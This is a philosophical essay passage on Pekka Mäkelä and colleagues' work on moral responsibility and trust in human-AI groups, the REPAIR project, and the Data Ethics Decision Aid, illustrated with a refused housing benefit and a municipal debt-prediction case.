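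*Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing* (2018), a paper from a robot philosophy conference in Vienna, had already identified three forms of argument for sharing responsibility and called them all invalid. The first starts from the fact that properties such as autonomy come in degrees. But a small degree of such a property need not bring any responsibility if responsibility begins only above a threshold. The second starts from responsibility gaps, but the lack of a responsible human doesn't make something else responsible, as List's hurricane example shows. The third appeals to Hanson's kind of extended agency. It fails if something can be part of the cause of a harm without being answerable for it, though Hanson would deny that this is possible.

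The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* takes a less strict view. It argues that in a company made up of people and AI, the people can still give the company a grasp of right and wrong, but that the company is to blame for a particular act only if people played an appropriate part in bringing it about. Mäkelä would blame the people, not the company. On both views, the machine's contribution adds nothing to anyone's guilt.

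### From robots to people who use AI

Hakli concluded in a talk for FCAI that AI research can be responsible but AI agents can't. Responsibility then has to be divided among people. The Academy of Finland funded a project on this, ERROR-AI (Ethical Risks and Responsibility of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence), from September 2020 to August 2024. According to the University of Helsinki, the project aimed to find legitimate ways of allocating responsibility among those who develop and use AI, by studying actual cases instead of imagined future ones. The university's description reports no results, and the work discussed here has not produced a scheme for allocating responsibility.

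*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025), by Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues including Hakli and Mäkelä, is the later paper closest to this subject. It relies on imagined cases and concerns devices that take over part of a person's thinking. Such a device isn't autonomous, so they distinguish a person extended by one from a group of two agents. Under the conditions they adopt, a person counts as a moral agent if she can choose freely, can work out what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on the result.

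In three of their cases, a device gives a person an ability they lacked. Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he doesn't notice when he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions lets him take them into account, and he becomes responsible in situations where he wasn't before. In three other cases, a device takes an ability away. Reko, who is overworked, gets an assistant that plans his day and drafts his messages. It gradually takes over his choices, until he no longer has full control of them.

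Telakivi and colleagues treat the helmet as part of Riku but the assistant as something outside Reko that suppresses his agency, because they hold that whatever makes someone a moral agent belongs to that agent. This matches most people's intuitions, but it requires knowing whether a device helps or harms before deciding whether it is part of the person. The boundary between person and device therefore can't be used to find out who is responsible. They seem to see this, and recommend judging case by case. The designer or the user may be responsible, depending largely on whether the user chose the device and knew the risks.

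The paper's acknowledgements list the Kone Foundation, the Nordic funder NordForsk, and the SRC under grant number 353400. That number matches none of the known ETAIROS grants and probably belongs to REPAIR.

### An illustration: a refused benefit

Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that reads applications and recommends decisions. The system recommends refusing a woman housing benefit that she is entitled to. An official follows the recommendation, and she loses her flat.

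On Hakli and Mäkelä's account, the system bears no share of the responsibility, and wouldn't even if it were far more intelligent than the official. Saying that "the system decided" may explain how the refusal came about, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame.

Whether the official is responsible for the refusal depends on her control and knowledge. If she has time to read the file, can see the reasons for the recommendation and is free to overrule it, she is responsible. If she sees only a score and has three minutes per case, she has a good excuse. After a few years she may be in Reko's position, approving recommendations without really choosing to. Her excuse would be better than his, because her employer picked her assistant, while he picked his own. The ETHOS workshops, which Helsinki and four other Nordic institutions began in August 2026, address the similar problem of how to keep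 human responsibility from becoming merely symbolic when AI is too fast or complex for people to follow.

List could blame the agency itself if its procedures allow it to recognise and act on moral reasons. Mäkelä's view of groups implies that the blame belongs to people inside it, such as the managers who bought the system and set the caseload. The supplier is also a group, so its designers and directors are to blame if they knew of the fault or neglected to test for it. A court could still order the agency to pay the benefit with compensation, since legal liability doesn't have to follow moral blame. But Mäkelä's account gives no rule for dividing the blame between the managers and the designers.

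It also doesn't settle who is responsible when everyone has been careful. The supplier may have tested the system thoroughly and the official may have checked the file, and the error may still have been impossible to find. One could argue that the managers remain responsible, because they knowingly chose a system whose mistakes they couldn't predict. List leans this way when he says that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse manufacturers and operators. The managers knew that the system would sometimes wrong an applicant but could not have known that it would wrong this one, so whether Hakli and Mäkelä can agree depends on whether the knowledge condition requires knowledge of the particular case.

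## Mäkelä on trust and his contacts with public bodies

The woman who applies for housing benefit has to rely on the agency's software. She may also trust the officials who use it, which many philosophers regard as a different attitude from reliance. We are annoyed when a lift breaks down, but we may feel betrayed when a friend lets us down, because we expected goodwill or commitment from her as well as a result. Philosophers agree that people could coordinate very little without trust, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, they disagree substantially about what it is.

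Philip Pettit's account of trust bears most directly on Mäkelä's early work. Suppose Anna lends Ben her car and lets him see that she is counting on him to bring it back. Pettit argues in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004) that Anna trusts Ben, in the full sense, if she expects that showing her reliance will give him more reason to prove reliable. She may expect this because she thinks he is trustworthy, or because he wants people to think well of him and lending him the car shows him that she does.

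Mäkelä discussed this desire in "Desire for Esteem as a Reason for Trust?", a chapter in a 2013 volume that he edited with Cynthia Townley. According to his CV on the University of Helsinki portal, he first gave it as a talk in 2005, at a workshop he organised in Rome on trust, responsibility and social capital. The title is a question, and any answer credited to him here would be a guess. The idea is attractive because Ben needn't be a good person as long as he cares what Anna thinks. But a desire for esteem gives him a reason to seem reliable, which is enough only when Anna can check. Boeing, for example, surely wanted airlines to think well of it even as it kept quiet about the changes to the 737 MAX.

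### Trust in groups that include machines

Software presumably doesn't want esteem, so Pettit's second mechanism can't apply to it. In "Trust and Coordinated Group Action", a paper for the 2024 Robophilosophy conference in Aarhus, Mäkelä and Hakli considered what could remain of trust in machines. Their abstract in Aarhus University's *Robots in Groups* starts with groups of people, who they hold must trust each other to coordinate smoothly. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs each need to believe that the other intends to do their part and has a suitable reason for doing it. Each also needs beliefs about what the other believes about them.

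They then ask whether a robot could take part in the "we-mode", Tuomela's term for acting as a member of a group instead of for oneself. The prisoner's dilemma, on which Mäkelä wrote his master's thesis, illustrates the difference. Each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Someone who asks "what should I do?" will therefore defect, while someone who asks "what should we do?" will compare the joint results and cooperate. Trust matters to people who reason as a team partly because a person who cooperates will lose badly if the other doesn't reason in the same way.

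Mäkelä and Hakli suggest dividing trust into two components. The first, reliability or predictability, applies to machines as well as people. The second is normative and concerns what we may hold someone to. For machines, it comes down to whether people develop and use them responsibly. This fits Mäkelä and Hakli's argument that a robot's history makes it unfit to be held responsible. It also gives the benefits applicant a sensible way to think about "trustworthy AI", since she can ask how often the system is wrong and whether the officials and suppliers are doing their jobs.

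It is less clear that coordination presupposes trust in any rich sense. Drivers keep to the same side of the road because a collision would be bad for everyone, and they can do this without any view of one another's goodwill. Mäkelä and Hakli could reply that carrying a sofa together takes more than that, or that they have a thinner kind of trust in mind. But if the thinner kind is enough, robots may qualify for it.

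Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, take a similar view of care robots. They accept that nobody can have an intimate relationship with a robot, but think robots can be trustworthy in a rational sense and in a thin motivational one. They propose "sociotechnical trust", which people place in a team of humans and robots. Their difference from Mäkelä and Hakli is partly verbal, but it matters when a team fails and no individual in it was careless, because someone who trusted the team could say that the team let her down. Mäkelä's view of groups makes it hard to turn that complaint into moral blame.

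People may also trust a machine that isn't trustworthy. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) separates three questions: whether we can trust robots, whether they can be trustworthy, and whether we should trust them. Kamil Mamak, a RADAR researcher who spoke at the same workshop as Mäkelä and Hakli, pointed to research suggesting that people who work with robots may have trouble judging a situation accurately. He worried that treating the robot as a teammate would make it even less clear who is responsible.

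### What an ethical method needs

"Can Robots Care and Be Trusted?", sometimes listed among Mäkelä's publications, was a workshop at the same conference. Naonori Kodate and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin moderated it. Mäkelä was one of several speakers, so the workshop's general claims about care robots aren't necessarily his. His talk was about the "ethics industry" that has grown up to meet demands for responsible AI.

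According to the abstract in Aarhus University's *Can Robots Care and Be Trusted?*, he argued that such methods need "dynamic institutional moral reasons sensitivity". This seems to mean roughly that an institution can recognise moral reasons for and against what it is doing, act on them, and keep doing so as circumstances change. He regards this as the core of value-sensitive design, in which designers consider from the start the values of those a system affects. Without it, he thinks, ethics tools can't avoid "ethics washing" or its opposite, "ethics bashing", the dismissal of ethics as useless.

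The criterion is hard to apply from outside. An agency that holds meetings and revises documents may look sensitive to moral reasons when it would have done the same thing anyway. The criterion is also in some tension with Mäkelä's work on groups. List holds companies responsible partly because they can make moral judgements and act on them, and institutions that are sensitive to moral reasons seem to meet that condition. Mäkelä could answer that the members supply the sensitivity, just as they supply a group's aims and procedures. On that reading, people arrange an institution's sensitivity and remain responsible for arranging it well.

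### REPAIR

Mäkelä's main project on such methods is REPAIR (Valuable Breakages: Repair and Renewal of Algorithmic Systems). People tend to notice infrastructure only when it fails, so the researchers study failures to learn how to improve algorithmic systems. The Research Council of Finland's *Valuable breakages* names equality, openness, autonomy and participation as the values that the improved systems should serve. The researchers count damage to trust as a breakage, along with technical faults. Minna Ruckenstein of the University of Helsinki leads the consortium, which includes Tampere University, LUT University and the research institute Demos.

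The Academy of Finland's *Funding decisions* (2022) lists seven REPAIR grants for the first three years, totalling €2.94 million. Mäkelä's was a little under a tenth of the total. Its decision number shows that the SRC grant acknowledged in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* was for REPAIR. According to the University of Helsinki, a further €178,800 funds his part from October 2025 to September 2028.

That part is Trust and Value-Sensitive Design. According to the University of Helsinki, its researchers study how to create practical frameworks that guide the design and introduction of algorithmic systems in a socially sustainable way that enhances trust. They combine philosophical analysis of trust, safety, security and shared public values with practical work alongside the Data School at Utrecht University. Enhancing trust is a risky aim by itself, because an applicant who trusts a faulty system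 is worse off than one who doubts it. Mäkelä and Hakli's division of trust suggests a safer aim of making the system predictable and its users responsible, and letting trust follow from that.

The Data School contributes the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), a set of questions that a project team discusses around a large poster. Aline Franzke, Mirko Schäfer and a group of students began developing it with the City of Utrecht in 2016. Utrecht University's *Mirko Schäfer appointed Visiting Professor to University of Helsinki* (2022) announced that Schäfer had joined Mäkelä's institute as a visiting professor that year. In the University of Helsinki's *Bridging Data, Society, and Collaboration*, Schäfer recalls that his Utrecht colleagues gave several DEDA workshops in Helsinki. The Data School's Finnish handbook (2022) credits its translation to REPAIR and Finland's Digital and Population Data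 Services Agency.

### DEDA on a case of debt

Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Values and Technological Change*, describe a DEDA session from October 2018 in a small Dutch municipality where many residents had money problems. Officials wanted an algorithm that would identify people at high risk of financial trouble, so that the municipality could offer help before things got worse. They used an older version of DEDA. The current poster, Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* (2025), has 49 numbered questions, and a group working on the same project today would go through them like this:

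1. **Values.** Each person writes down one or two personal values and one or two of the organisation's, before any discussion. The Dutch officials cared about residents' wellbeing and about not discriminating.
2. **Purpose.** The group discusses why the project exists, whom it affects and what will happen as a result of its findings. The officials saw that turning up unannounced to offer help could seem patronising and invasive, and wanted people to be free to refuse.
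3. **Technical matters.** These cover the data, the algorithm and its errors, anonymisation, presentation, and access to the results. The group would check who is missing from the data and whether something apparently neutral, such as low literacy, stands in for a person's origin.
4. **Social matters.** The group considers privacy, bias, openness, responsibility and long-term effects. It would ask whether residents can object or opt out, and whether anyone could use the list for another purpose. A list of people likely to fall into debt might well interest a fraud investigator.
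5. **Conclusion.** Participants return to their values and place each one beside the part of the project that affects it most. They then decide under what conditions the project can go ahead.

The questions about errors show why technical choices are also ethical ones. Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (2026) explains three common measures. Precision is the share of flagged people the system was right to flag, recall is the share of at-risk people it finds, and accuracy is the share of all its predictions that are correct.

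Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 residents will get into serious debt. The system flags 800 people, including 400 of those 500. Its precision is 400/800, or 50%, and its recall is 400/500, or 80%. Its accuracy is 95%, because it also correctly leaves 9,100 people unflagged, but a system that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate too. No measure can settle whether helping 400 people justifies approaching another 400 who don't need help, so the officials would have to decide.

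### Whether DEDA changes decisions

There is little evidence that DEDA changes what public bodies end up doing. Siffels and colleagues held workshops with more than sixty organisations and analysed their notes from eleven of them, but they do not know how the organisations followed up. Their account therefore leaves open whether the municipality built its debt system.

Some sessions changed what officials thought they were entitled to decide. In September 2018, a large government organisation was considering a website that would show each citizen different information. The project had seemed uncontroversial, but during the session the participants realised that it affected equal access to government information. They concluded that they had no mandate to decide the matter, so politicians should discuss it.

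Other sessions went less well. One city council required an ethical assessment of every data project, and some project managers came only because they had to. In one workshop, participants responded to the problems they found by changing how they presented their project, for instance by calling it a pilot. This looks like a failure by Mäkelä's criterion, since the moral reasons changed the presentation but not the project. Siffels and colleagues also note that some sessions took place too late for anyone to change the design easily.

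The workshops also exposed ordinary failures of responsibility. One data protection officer first heard of a project at the workshop itself, and said afterwards that he would never approve it. In another municipality, a participant thought the alderwoman in charge had not been properly informed before she made her decision. Writing her name under "ultimately responsible" would answer DEDA's question, but it wouldn't give her the knowledge that moral responsibility requires. This gap, at least, is avoidable, and the people who should have informed her may be to blame.

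Siffels and colleagues ran the workshops themselves and charged for them, so their favourable findings call for some caution, though they report the failures frankly. The Data School also gives participants questionnaires before and after a session, but these cover what people know about data ethics, not what becomes of their projects. Utrecht University reports in *We want to take part in shaping the digital society* that Iris Muis of the Data School has given at least 200 workshops and lectures in more than 50 municipalities, which shows demand for them.

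In Finland, Frida Alizadeh Westerling and Lucy Truong held two DEDA workshops with City of Espoo staff who were developing an AI service tool. They worked for Trust-M, a project in the same SRC programme as REPAIR. Alizadeh Westerling reports in *The 1st International DEDA Seminar* that their presentation at the Data School's first international seminar was about how to involve stakeholders. A better test of DEDA would compare project plans from before and after a session, ideally alongside similar projects whose teams did not use it.

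### Talks, panels and advisory work

Mäkelä's CV on the University of Helsinki portal records these contacts with public bodies and public debate about AI and digitalisation:

| Date | Contact | Project named in the CV |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2018 | Talk with Hakli at the State Treasury on responsibility in AI and robotics | None |
| 29 October 2018 | Talk with Hakli in Joensuu on responsibility and robotics, at an event on cultural environments | None |
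| Undated | Member of the ethics unit for the Sitra Rulebook, and one of its authors | None |
| 30 August 2023 | Invited discussion at Sitra on AI and rights concerning knowledge | None |
| 8 September 2023 | Panel at an SRC event | SILE |
| 18 September 2023 | SRC dialogue at the Ministry of Transport and Communications on assessing the social effects of digitalisation and automation | None, only the SRC |
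| 24 November 2023 | Panel on AI, schools and leadership | None |

Both 2018 talks predate ETAIROS and REPAIR. The Rulebook is guidance from Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, for organisations that share data. It is the only entry in the table that credits Mäkelä with helping to write something for others to use. The other entries show that he took part, and none is evidence that he influenced a decision.

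The ministry dialogue is the easiest to mistake for ETAIROS work. It is more likely connected to REPAIR, Mäkelä's own SRC project, though the CV doesn't confirm this. SILE was a separate SRC project. In a SILE study that appears in India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko found that the people drafting the law on automated decisions hardly expected citizens to understand the technology, yet relied on them to notice its mistakes. Koulu also has a REPAIR grant, which may explain why Mäkelä joined a SILE panel.

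Mäkelä's contact with government began before his work on AI. In January 2004 he was an expert member of the Finnish delegation, led by justice minister Johannes Koskinen, to an international forum in Stockholm on preventing genocide.

RADAR's newest work on responsibility is the ETHOS workshop series on high-stakes decisions, which runs until March 2028. The Swedish research programme WASP-HS funds it, and the University of Helsinki lists Aarhus University, Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, the University of Vaasa and Chalmers University of Technology as partners. The university's entry doesn't list any individuals, so it is unclear whether Mäkelä is involved.

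The systems that ETHOS deals with are a hard case for Mäkelä and Hakli's division of trust. People who can't understand how a system works may still learn from its record how reliable it usually is, but they can't tell whether it is wrong in a particular case. The less they know, the weaker the grounds for holding them responsible.
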